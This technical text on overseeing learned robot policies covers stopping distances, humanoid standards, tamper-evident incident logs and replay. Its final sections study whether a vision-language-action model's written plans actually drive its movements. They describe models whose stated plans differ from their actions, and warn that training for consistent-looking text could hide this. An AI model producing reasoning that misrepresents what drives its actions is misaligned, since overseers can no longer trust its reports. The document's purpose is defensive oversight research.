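When a protective stop begins, there must be enough distance for the robot to come to rest before the person reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification whose content is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

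S_h is the distance the person travels before the robot has stopped, S_r is the distance the robot travels during the reaction time, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r account for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively.

If T_r is the reaction time, T_s the stopping time, v_h the person's speed and v_r the robot's speed, and the robot brakes with constant deceleration, the first three terms are

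S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s), S_r = v_r T_r, S_s = v_r T_s / 2.

The standard value for a walking person is 1.6 m/s. For a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a stopping time of 0.3 s and automatic detection in 0.1 s, the result is

1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 ≈ 0.77 m.

The table repeats the calculation for two slower reactions. The middle reaction time in the table is the longest for the policy in the running example, if we assume, optimistically, that the policy responds to a person by stopping.

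| What starts the stop | Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.05 m | 0.075 m | 0.77 m |
| The policy | 0.576 s | 1.40 m | 0.29 m | 0.075 m | 1.76 m |
| An overseer | 1 s | 2.08 m | 0.50 m | 0.075 m | 2.66 m |

These totals leave out the intrusion term C and the two measurement terms, so a real installation needs more space. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues give C = 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 mm adds almost 13 cm.

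Most of the distance comes from the person's walking speed. Halving the robot's speed in the first row would shorten the distance by only 6 cm if the stopping time stayed the same, whereas each additional 0.1 s of reaction time adds 21 cm. Using a faster sensor therefore shortens the distance more than slowing the robot does, although a slower robot does less damage if it hits someone.

Stopping completely whenever a person comes near would waste a lot of time. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows down proportionally as the person crosses the outer field and stops when they reach the inner one. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each part of the arm with spheres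 that grow as the robot speeds up, and recalculates the required distance every 0.1 s. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions.

### When cutting power is the wrong response

When power is lost, a magnetic gripper can drop its load, and an arm without adequate brakes can sag. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 now requires the arm to remain in a safe position after a power failure and addresses the hazards of gravity and stored energy. The integrator still has to check whether the gripper will hold its load.

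A stop can also prolong an injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes between contact that pushes a person who can move away and contact that clamps them. If an arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, cutting the power and engaging the brakes leaves the hand trapped. It would be better if the arm backed away slowly or a bystander could push it aside. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single stopping response is safe in every situation, and that the robot may instead need to move to the state with the least risk for its current task.

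The problem is greatest for humanoids. Some weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, and one that loses power can fall on someone. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, and braking too hard can make it fall. Ding and colleagues note that a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. They measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the physical stop alone and estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the entire response. In that time a person can walk almost 1.8 m, and the robot's workspace was only 3 m by 1.5 m. The estimate assumes the wireless message arrives normally. If it doesn't and the watchdog has to wait its full 192 ms, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds, the longest stop in their disconnection trials.

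Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1. Category 2 seems closer, because the robot needs power to stay standing, but a category 2 stop does not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850. The software that keeps the robot upright is also proprietary and has no established failure rate, so they don't claim certification for the complete system.

The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself to protect people nearby. Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, which is more reliable protection for now.

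### Standards for balancing robots in 2026

The European Union listed ISO 10218:2025 as a harmonised standard on September 7, 2026, a listing that helps manufacturers show they meet their legal duties. The matching US standard, R15.06-2025, is voluntary (Robotics 24/7, *How suppliers are preparing for new robot safety standards*).

Neither closes the gap for robots that must balance. When the new project was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

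ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It covers legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. By June 2026, ISO had opened a consultation on the committee draft among the committee's members. The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. A second part will cover integrating the robots into workplaces. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

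More than 120 experts from 17 countries are helping develop an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots. They aim to publish it around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3 (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*). Until then, companies can use the draft as a guide, but its requirements may change.

China has moved faster with national standards. Its first six for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, and recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Most of the requirements the newspaper describes concern performance, such as grasping rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time. A speed limit doesn't specify what a humanoid should do when it loses power.

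### Movements that pass every check

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the water on the dinner table, and it picks up a bottle of clear cleaning fluid instead. It carries the bottle at 0.2 m/s and sets it down gently. None of the equipment described here would stop it, because the joints stay within their limits, the commands arrive on time, the images match the arm's movement and nobody is too close. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues more generally that a dependable controller can't determine whether a goal is appropriate.

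Engineers could add a rule against moving cleaning products, but they would have to foresee the need for it and have software that recognises those products. Force limits can also miss damage, because ISO 10218-2 sets them according to what a human body can withstand, and a grip well below those limits can still crush an egg.

Slow mistakes like these do leave an overseer time to step in, and a learned failure detector might help someone notice them.

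## Recording what the policy saw, predicted and sent

When a robot breaks something, hurts someone or nearly does either, investigators need to know what happened in the seconds before. No witness can recall 50 commands a second, and a VLA policy doesn't store its past predictions, so other software has to log both while the robot runs.

### From flight recorders to the "ethical black box"

The idea of a black box for robots comes from aviation. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "black box" to the Royal Air Force of the late 1940s, where it meant navigational instruments. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 values. Road vehicles have had a standard for similar devices since 2004.

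Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots in 2017. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. The 2022 paper turns the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. The recorder logs sensor readings, commanded and actual motor positions, and a code for each decision with an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected". When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

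The draft suggests recording movements every two seconds and camera images every ten, but a robot driven by a VLA policy needs a much denser log, because an entire collision could happen between two such records. The decision code is harder to adapt, because a VLA policy need not output any decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let investigators find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. That may be true of a separate program that reasons in explicit steps, but it is not true of a VLA policy's unlabelled activations.

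*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested a black box in an accident staged with volunteers in Bristol. In the scenario, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffled with a colleague and later fell while lifting a box. Two investigators who had not watched the scene interviewed the participants and examined the log, which held 12 values per second. All the values dropped to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had arranged. They could not establish whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of it.

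A recorder that loses its connection might also write zeros, so logging the supply voltage and a regular signal from the recorder itself would help. The accident was staged, so it is weaker evidence than a real case. It is unclear whether any investigation of a robot accident in 2025 or 2026 depended on such a log.

### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component so that investigators can assess how each one contributed to an incident. In a VLA-driven robot, these components include image processing, the policy, any smoothing or safety filter, and the motor controller.

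| Record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Synchronised timestamps | Did the cup move before or after the policy's last image? |
| Camera frames | Was the cup in view? |
| Joint state | Did the arm follow its commands? |
| Exact instruction and any subtask text | Did the policy attempt the wrong task, or the right one badly? |
| Model, software and hardware versions, settings and calibration | Which system failed, and do other robots use it? |
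| Random seed or starting noise | Would the policy predict the same movement again? |
| Whole predicted chunk | Where was the arm heading when a stop or a new chunk intervened? |
| Status of each command: executed, altered or discarded | Did the movement come from the policy or from a safety filter? |
| Alarms, with scores and thresholds | Did a warning come early enough to help? |
| Stops and their causes | What stopped the arm, and how far did it move afterwards? |
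| Who was in control | Did the policy or a person cause the movement? |

The log should contain the camera frames as the policy received them, after cropping and resizing. A small cup may be obvious in the original picture but only a few pixels wide in the resized one.

The log has to record the exact instruction because small changes in wording can affect whether the robot succeeds. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026), a simulated robot running π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 32 attempts when told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", and in 22 of 32 when "in the bowl" was repeated after each object. A log entry that summarised the task as "cube and banana into bowl" would not show which wording the robot had received.

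For a flow-matching policy, saving the starting noise is safer than saving the random seed. A seed reproduces the noise only if the software uses the same random number generator and calls it in the same order.

Commands can change after the policy predicts them. Li and colleagues point out in their description of the FluxVLA platform that post-processing determines what the robot finally receives. If a filter shortens a movement, the log needs to include the predicted command, the shortened command and the name of the filter.

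*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording not only who was in control but also when control changed, what information supported the transfer and whether the recipient accepted it. Without these details, an investigator can't tell a failed takeover from one that never began.

Customers who use a policy as an online service depend on the provider for some of these records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that investigators may have to examine an approximation of the system that failed, and often rely on the provider's voluntary cooperation. A customer can save every request and response, and any version number the provider supplies. The contract should require the provider to keep the old model available for an investigation.

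### Clocks that disagree

Cameras, computers and motor controllers can each have their own clock. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 ms in an hour, or more than three command intervals. If the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, its position in the joint data will be 3.6 cm away from its position in the image with the same timestamp. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the cup fell before the arm reached it.

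The ethical black box standard requires each record to include both the robot's time and the recorder's time, so engineers can measure the difference between the two clocks. They can also synchronise the devices with the Precision Time Protocol, which is accurate to about a microsecond on suitable hardware. The log should include when the camera took each image as well as when the image arrived, because otherwise a delayed image will look newer than it is.

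### How much storage this takes

An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes, so three cameras at 30 frames a second produce about 49 GB an hour. Commands of fourteen four-byte values, sent 50 times a second, add up to only 10 MB an hour.

Activations are the largest item. For an assumed model with 18 layers, 800 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, stored at 16 bits, one prediction produces

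18 × 800 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 59 MB.

This counts one output per layer and leaves out the action expert. The table assumes two predictions a second, as in the running example.

| Data | Storage per hour |
|---|---|
| Three cameras, all frames, uncompressed | 49 GB |
| Only the images used for predictions, uncompressed | 3.3 GB |
| Commands sent to the arm | 10 MB |
| Whole chunks of 50 commands | 20 MB |
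| Starting noise | 20 MB |
| One summary vector (4 kB) per prediction | 29 MB |
| All activations | 425 GB |

Recording everything continuously would take about 3.8 TB per eight-hour shift. Video compression can shrink the camera data, perhaps by a factor of 50, but it usually changes the pixels slightly, so the decompressed images no longer exactly match what the policy received. A sensible compromise is to keep exact copies of the images used for predictions and compress the full video for people to watch. Together with the commands, chunks, noise and summary vectors, these recordings take around 4.3 GB an hour, or 35 GB a shift.

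A rolling buffer keeps the latest data in memory and saves it only after a trigger, which could be an alarm, a stop, a takeover or a sudden rise in force. One minute of uncompressed video and all activations takes almost 8 GB, which fits in an ordinary workstation's memory. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends recording near misses, repeated retries and human corrections, since these can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

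A buffer may lose the record of harm that is noticed late. If the robot puts cleaning fluid on the dinner table and nobody notices for an hour, no alarm or stop will have triggered a save of the relevant minute. A power failure can also erase a buffer held in memory. It therefore makes sense to write the 4.3 GB an hour continuously and use the buffer for bulkier data.

Even then, storing all activations is rarely worthwhile. Anyone who has the model and the exact inputs can recompute them, as Abbas and Seraj did for recorded decisions. The inputs for one prediction take less than half a megabyte, compared with 59 MB for the activations.

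### File formats for operation and for training

Robot developers have not settled on one data format. In *RIO*, Ortega-Kral, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare their robot software with eight other frameworks, which use five kinds of format between them. Four formats are especially relevant here.

| Format | What it stores | What an investigator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| ROS bag | Messages that programs exchange through the Robot Operating System, a common software framework | Anything a program never sent as a message, such as the unused half of a chunk |
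| MCAP | Timestamped messages in almost any encoding; now the default for new ROS 2 bags | The same |
| RLDS | Episodes divided into steps, each with an observation, an action and often a reward | Delays, discarded commands, stops and model versions, unless developers add them |
| LeRobot dataset | Tables of states and actions, with camera images usually as video | The same, and often the true time of each frame |

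Operational formats preserve the irregular timing of messages, while training formats usually arrange the data in evenly spaced steps, each with one set of images, one joint state and one action. LeRobot, for example, calculates timestamps by default from the frame number and frame rate, so a 300 ms network stall before an accident may not appear in the data.

Li and colleagues note that shared formats such as RLDS and LeRobot don't by themselves reconcile details such as camera order, control rate, coordinate frames and normalisation statistics. Policies often output scaled numbers, which the normalisation statistics convert into joint angles or distances. Without those statistics, an investigator may have the complete action chunk and still not know where the arm was going.

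Engineers can record operations in MCAP and export selected parts, including human corrections, for training. They should keep the original recording, because the export may discard information that an investigation needs.

### Making tampering visible

A company under investigation has a motive to alter its robot's log. The checksum in the draft ethical black box standard detects accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

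A hash chain makes this harder. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short code, called a digest, that changes if the data changes. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, calculates the digest of record i as

hᵢ = SHA-256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)),

where uᵢ is the content, vᵢ the format version, hᵢ₋₁ the previous digest and C a function that arranges them in a standard order. Editing an old record changes its digest and breaks the link to the next record.

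On 103 simulated humanoid trajectories, the system detected all 412 corruptions that Li introduced and needed only 1.72% more storage than plain records. Writing was slow, though, because the prototype checks the entire chain before it adds a record. Adding 500 records took 52 seconds, an average of 104 ms each, or about five of the arm's control periods. Li suggests remedies such as adding records in batches. One digest per second might be enough for many sites.

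Someone could still delete the whole log and build a new chain. To guard against this, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) signs the latest digest at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history can vanish without immediate detection. Who runs the service also matters because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out, a log whose integrity depends on trusting its operator is inadequate when the operator is a party to the dispute. This would apply to a robot manufacturer that stores its customers' logs.

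A hardware security module keeps cryptographic keys secret even from the robot's own computer, so it can still help to expose changes to older records after an intruder has taken over that computer. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes such a system. Records written after the takeover may be false from the start, and a hash chain won't reveal this because it only shows whether records were changed later.

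### The privacy of people on camera

The robot's cameras also film visitors, children and passers-by who never agreed to it. In a home, a wrist camera may capture letters, medicines or a phone screen. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive parts of the log, restricting access by role and keeping only what an investigation requires. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests publishing redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete logs.

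Redaction conflicts with replay, because blurring a face changes the image that goes into the policy. One solution is to give most staff blurred video, keep the originals encrypted, and delete them early if no incident occurs. The law may require some logs to be kept longer. For spoken instructions, the transcript is usually enough, but an investigator who suspects faulty speech recognition will need the recording.

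### Why a replay may not reproduce the run

The simplest replay shows the recorded video beside the recorded commands. Investigators have to run the policy again on the recorded inputs to find out whether it would have acted differently under other conditions.

Timing alone can make a replay differ from the original run. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with 30 Hz cameras, a policy that runs about twice a second and a 200 Hz controller. Suppose images arrive at 0.35 and 0.60 seconds and the policy runs at 0.50 seconds. The policy should use the first image, but in ordinary robot software the choice can depend on how the computer schedules its programs, so a replay might use a different image.

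Zhao and colleagues prove that a replay will produce the same sequence of outputs if the log fixes:

- the external inputs and the starting state of each component
- when each component ran and when its output became available
- how the software handled late data
- the seeds or actual outputs of any random process

The proof also requires deterministic code, fixed rules for choosing inputs and a delay in every feedback loop. Each output then depends only on earlier values, which are the same in both runs, so the next output must be the same too.

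This result doesn't guarantee identical arithmetic on graphics cards. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *EigenAI* (2026) identifies the card's generation, the mathematical libraries and the inference software as sources of variation. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a model assigned robot images to a fixed set of action codes, and 2.5–8% of 10,240 assignments differed between two types of Nvidia card. The log should therefore name the graphics card as well as the model.

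A robot policy on a shared server could also give different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling switched off. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times under that setting and produced 80 different answers, all identical up to the 102nd token. The answers differed because the server processed requests in groups of varying size, which altered the arithmetic. With code designed to prevent this, the model gave the same answer every time. A local model that handles one request at a time is easier to reproduce, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay in that case with a fixed seed.

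Investigators who can reproduce one chunk may still be unable to reproduce the whole rollout. A tiny difference in movement can change how an object slips, which changes the next image and then the next chunk. Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged policies from the same simulated starting conditions, and about a third of the paired outcomes changed. One policy succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts, then in 8 when the same 16 were rerun. Results on physical robots vary too. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one trained policy on a low-cost arm scored 7 out of 10, then 2 out of 10 six days later. Investigators therefore learn very little about an accident if they repeat the task once and the cup stays upright.

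### A cup knocked over

Suppose someone tells the arm in the running example to put a plate in the sink, and it knocks over a cup on the way. The times in this log are invented, but they follow the earlier assumptions of 76 ms for a prediction and one second for the overseer.

| Time | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The computer sends image set 41, with the cup upright beside the plate. |
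| 76 ms | Chunk 41 arrives. Its path leads through the cup. |
| 80 ms | The controller switches to chunk 41. |
| 420 ms | The motor currents rise, and the next video frame shows the cup tilting. |
| 500 ms | The computer sends image set 42, with the cup tipping over. |
| 580 ms | The controller switches to chunk 42, and the arm continues towards the plate. |
| 1,080 ms | The controller switches to chunk 43, with the same result. |
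| 1,420 ms | The overseer's stop arrives. The controller discards the rest of chunk 43 and brakes. |

If the clocks agree and the log is intact, an investigator can establish that the cup was in view when the policy made its prediction and that the predicted path already led through it. If the commands sent match chunk 41, no safety filter diverted the arm. If the joint readings match the commands, the arm didn't slip. The investigator can also establish that the overseer's stop arrived 50 commands after the contact and, from the control record, that no person was steering the arm.

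If the video instead showed someone sliding the cup into the arm's path at 200 ms, the log would support a different explanation. The policy could not have avoided the cup, because the next images were sent at 500 ms and commands based on them began at 580 ms, 160 ms after the contact.

In the original case, though, the log doesn't show why chunk 41's path went through a visible cup, because several possible causes would leave the same records. The network may have failed to detect the cup or misjudged its distance. It may have learned from demonstrations in which people brushed objects aside. An unusual sample of starting noise could also have produced a path that the policy rarely predicts.

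Controlled replay can narrow the possible causes. An investigator could give the policy image set 41 with 100 different noise samples. If three of the paths hit the cup, the original sample was probably unlucky, but if 95 do, the policy has a consistent problem with this scene. The investigator could also edit the cup out of the images. If the path hardly changes, the cup had little influence on it, although flaws in the edited images may also affect the policy.

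Abbas and Seraj used this approach to find out why their robot dropped the cube before reaching the bowl. They replayed 21 of these decisions with the same images, joint state and noise, and changed only the instruction. When they renamed the cube, the policy still released it in all 21 cases. When they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube's name in the instruction, the policy released it in only one to three cases. They concluded that the policy had treated the banana as the object that belonged in the bowl. The replay shows that the wording affected the release, but their account of how the policy interpreted the instruction is still an inference.

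## Checking the plans that some policies state before they move

A log can show that an arm's path went through a visible cup without showing why. Some VLA policies produce a more informative output before they move, such as a written plan, a short command, a picture of the intended result or a path drawn over the camera image. An overseer could spot a mistake in this plan and correct it before the arm carries it out. This works only if the arm follows the plan and the overseer has time to check it.

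### What a person can read and change

A reasoning chain is text that a policy generates before it moves and then uses as an input when it computes its commands. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a version of OpenVLA to generate such a chain. The model follows a fixed order: it restates the task, lists the steps, picks the current subtask, names the next small movement ("move right"), gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects, and then outputs a command.

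Writing this text slows the policy, which generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA alone. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports 1 to 1.2 predictions a second with written reasoning and at least 3.5 without, so the text adds roughly 0.55 to 0.7 seconds per prediction. With the longer delay, a prediction in the running example would take 790 ms instead of 76 ms. The arm would have to execute 40 commands from each chunk instead of 25 to avoid running out, and its longest reaction time would rise from 576 ms to about 1.6 seconds.

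Engineers can save time by reusing text from earlier steps. Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan and other high-level parts of the text fixed for five steps, which made the policy 24% faster. Running a second copy of the policy to update the plan in the background made it 40% faster. *Fast ECoT* (2025) combines reuse with background updates and reduces latency by up to 7.5 times. However, the text an overseer sees may be older than the image behind the current commands, so the display should show the text's age.

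Subtask commands, such as those that Hi Robot's slower model sends to its faster one, are much shorter. A person can also issue these commands in place of the slower model. When Shi and colleagues had an expert type them, the faster model carried them out almost flawlessly.

Some policies state their plans as images instead of text, such as π0.7's subgoal images or the future camera frames that CoT-VLA predicts before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts only text as something a person can read or rewrite. That seems a little strict, since anyone can see that a picture shows the wrong cup in the sink, although correcting the picture while the arm is moving would be harder.

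Zawalski and colleagues trained one version of their policy to predict the next four gripper positions as well as the current one, and software can draw these over the camera image to show where the gripper is about to go. They describe the drawn path as a rough and imperfect guide to the coming motion. This version, which also reused object positions to save time, succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, compared with 69% for the original.

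| Readable step | What a person can read | What a person can edit | How often it changes | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chain | Plan, current subtask, next movement, object positions | Any of the text, if the software allows it | At every prediction, or less often for reused parts | About 0.55–0.7 s without reuse |
| Subtask command | One short phrase | The whole phrase | Every second in Hi Robot, or when the user speaks | Little, if the faster model keeps using the last command |
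| Predicted image | The intended scene | Very little while the arm is moving | Depends on the design | The time needed to generate the image, unless this happens in the background |
| Drawn path | The next few gripper positions | The coordinates, if they are part of the text | With the reasoning chain | The time needed for a few more tokens |

### The argument for relying on a stated plan

The argument that a written plan lets a person oversee the robot has four premises:

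1. The text is accurate.
2. The robot's commands depend on the text.
3. A person can read the text in time to act on it.
4. Only authorised people can change the text.

An overseer who doesn't check the stated plan for errors may accept one that is based on a mistake. Even when the plan is sound, the arm may do something else, so its motion needs to be checked against the plan. Both checks need to be fast enough for the overseer to intervene in time. Access to the tool for correcting plans also needs to be restricted, because an intruder could use it to steer the robot.

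### Is the text accurate?

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the π0 policy to write plans for ten simulated household tasks, and the plans were correct every time on these familiar tasks.

Plans are harder to check when they involve unfamiliar objects. When Zawalski and colleagues told their robot to pick up a screwdriver, it reached for a hammer, and the reasoning chain showed that the policy had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. Someone who read only the plan would probably have missed the mistake, because "pick up the screwdriver" was what the user wanted. The mistake becomes obvious if the display draws the labelled box over the video. The same goes for a robot that mistakes cleaning fluid for water, since its plan might read "pick up the water bottle".

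To measure accuracy, Shi and colleagues had a human evaluator judge whether each subtask command fitted both the user's request and the current image, without knowing which system had produced it. When GPT-4o was the slower model, it sometimes issued nonsense such as "pick up bermuda triangle", which any overseer would catch. It also issued "put the bowl into the bin" after a request to clear away the trash but not the dishes. This error is easier to miss because the command looks reasonable to anyone who has forgotten the request.

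Results from self-driving cars are less encouraging. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested models that write a scene description, a reason and a decision before they predict the car's path. In about 20,000 German driving scenes, their starting model's description matched the scene only 48% of the time. Further training raised this to 69%, and a rival training method reached 77%. Another AI model, Gemini, did the judging, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on what it was judging. These percentages don't transfer directly to robot arms, because a kitchen counter may be easier to describe than a street.

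### Do the commands depend on the text?

Foutter and colleagues write a policy that reasons before it acts as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o),

where o is the observation, z the text and a the movement. The first factor generates the text from the observation. The second generates the movement from the text *and* the observation, so the policy can compute its movement from the image and ignore what it has written.

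They call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the action. In their strictest definition of faithfulness, the second factor becomes π(a | z), so the observation can affect the movement only through the text. A robot arm could hardly meet this standard, because text such as "grasp the handle" doesn't give the handle's exact position and angle. It is more realistic to ask which parts of the movement the text controls, such as the choice of object.

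In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues provided the first evidence that editing the text could help a robot arm. On its hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup, their policy succeeded 32% of the time. In a new set of attempts, a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning chain accordingly, and the policy used the corrected chain for the next five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

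They also gave two policies without reasoning chains, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, one correction per attempt, which ChatGPT added to the instruction. Those policies benefited less. The experiment tested whether an edit helps, not whether people can spot an error by reading the text. The instruction was also correct throughout, so the new text didn't conflict with it.

Better performance alone doesn't show that the text controls the robot's motion. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on written reasoning but left the reasoning out of some examples so that the policy could also act without it. On the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, this policy succeeded about 90% of the time without generating any text, roughly as often as one that wrote out its reasoning. Much of the benefit apparently came from what the network learned in training. On a real robot, the policy that generated the text still performed best.

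The way engineers produce the training text is another reason for caution. Zawalski and colleagues had Gemini write plans and brief explanations to fit existing recordings of robot movements. The policy learned from these explanations, which need not match how the policy itself arrives at a movement.

### Swapping the names of objects

The 2026 experiment by Trinh and colleagues gives the clearest evidence so far that the text can steer an arm. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a reasoning chain, outputs ten commands and then repeats with new text. They ran it on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. All ten share one simulated scene, so the camera image fits every goal and only language specifies whether the policy should turn on the stove or put the wine bottle on the rack.

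The researchers made a text wrong by replacing every object name in it with another name from LIBERO, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They did this to the instruction, the reasoning chain or both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
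|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

In the third row, the policy received the wrong instruction and generated its reasoning from it. In the fourth, the researchers had the policy generate its reasoning from the correct instruction and the current image, then inserted that reasoning beside the wrong instruction before each set of commands.

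The last two rows show that the text influences the motion. The researchers changed only the reasoning, keeping the instructions and starting positions the same, and success rose by 47.8 percentage points. Once the instruction was wrong, the inserted text was the only input that still named the original goal. If the reasoning only restated what the camera showed, inserting it would have made no difference. Success improved on all ten tasks, which would happen about once in 1,024 experiments if the text had no effect.

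The second row shows that the text leaves out some of what determines the motion. The reasoning chain named the wrong objects before every set of commands, yet the robot still acted correctly in about three-quarters of attempts. In those attempts, anyone relying on the text would have expected the wrong movement.

Trinh and colleagues looked at five of these attempts, all at turning on the stove. In three, the altered text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it. Five attempts at one task can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a wrong plan is more likely to mislead the robot when the robot can physically carry it out.

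Before running the last combination, the researchers predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, but the actual gap was 38 points. Results also varied widely between tasks. Correct reasoning raised success at turning on the stove from 3% to 90%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10%.

The wrong instruction probably still influenced the movement, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The policy may perform badly when given two conflicting texts, whatever they say. The insertion method may also have interfered, because it duplicated the markers at the start and end of the reasoning. In a check at a single moment, reinserting the policy's own text unchanged altered its first command by up to a quarter of that command's largest movement component. Nobody measured the effect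 on success. A trial with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would also have helped, since some of the recovery may have come from removing the wrong text rather than supplying the right one.

The effect also depends on the task. In earlier runs on all four LIBERO suites, wrong reasoning reduced success by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. In the three suites other than Goal, the scene or a fixed type of task already determines much of what the robot has to do. Models also differ in whether they follow the instruction or the reasoning when the two conflict.

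### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

Most failures on the familiar tasks in Wu and colleagues' study came from the robot's movement rather than its plan. The robot might correctly plan to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese, so an overseer who read only the plan would have had no warning.

Foutter and colleagues found similar mismatches in driving. They added a cyclist to a photograph of a road and gave the edited image to several models. One model wrote that the car should slow down but predicted a path in which it sped up. Another, Alpamayo-1.5, generated a plan to yield and then a path in which the car steered without braking.

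They also trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check five links in each answer, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the stated reason fits the path, and then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. The share of answers in which all five links held rose from 28% to 61%.

Passing every check wouldn't prove that the text caused the movement, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A policy could compute its path directly from the image and generate a matching explanation alongside it. Training a policy to pass the checks might make this harder to notice, because the training rewards text that looks consistent. To find out whether the movement depends on the text, someone has to change the text and see whether the movement changes, as Trinh and colleagues did.

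### Can a person read it in time?

One of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning chains for the stove task has 52 words, which would take an overseer 13 seconds to read at an assumed four words a second. The policy writes a new chain every ten commands, or every half second at LIBERO's usual 20 Hz, so it would write 26 more in that time. Each attempt was limited to 300 commands, or 15 seconds.

Pausing the robot until someone has read the text would mean 13 seconds of reading for every half second of movement. Showing only what has changed is more practical. A new plan might appear once or twice a minute, and software could highlight any object in it that the instruction doesn't mention.

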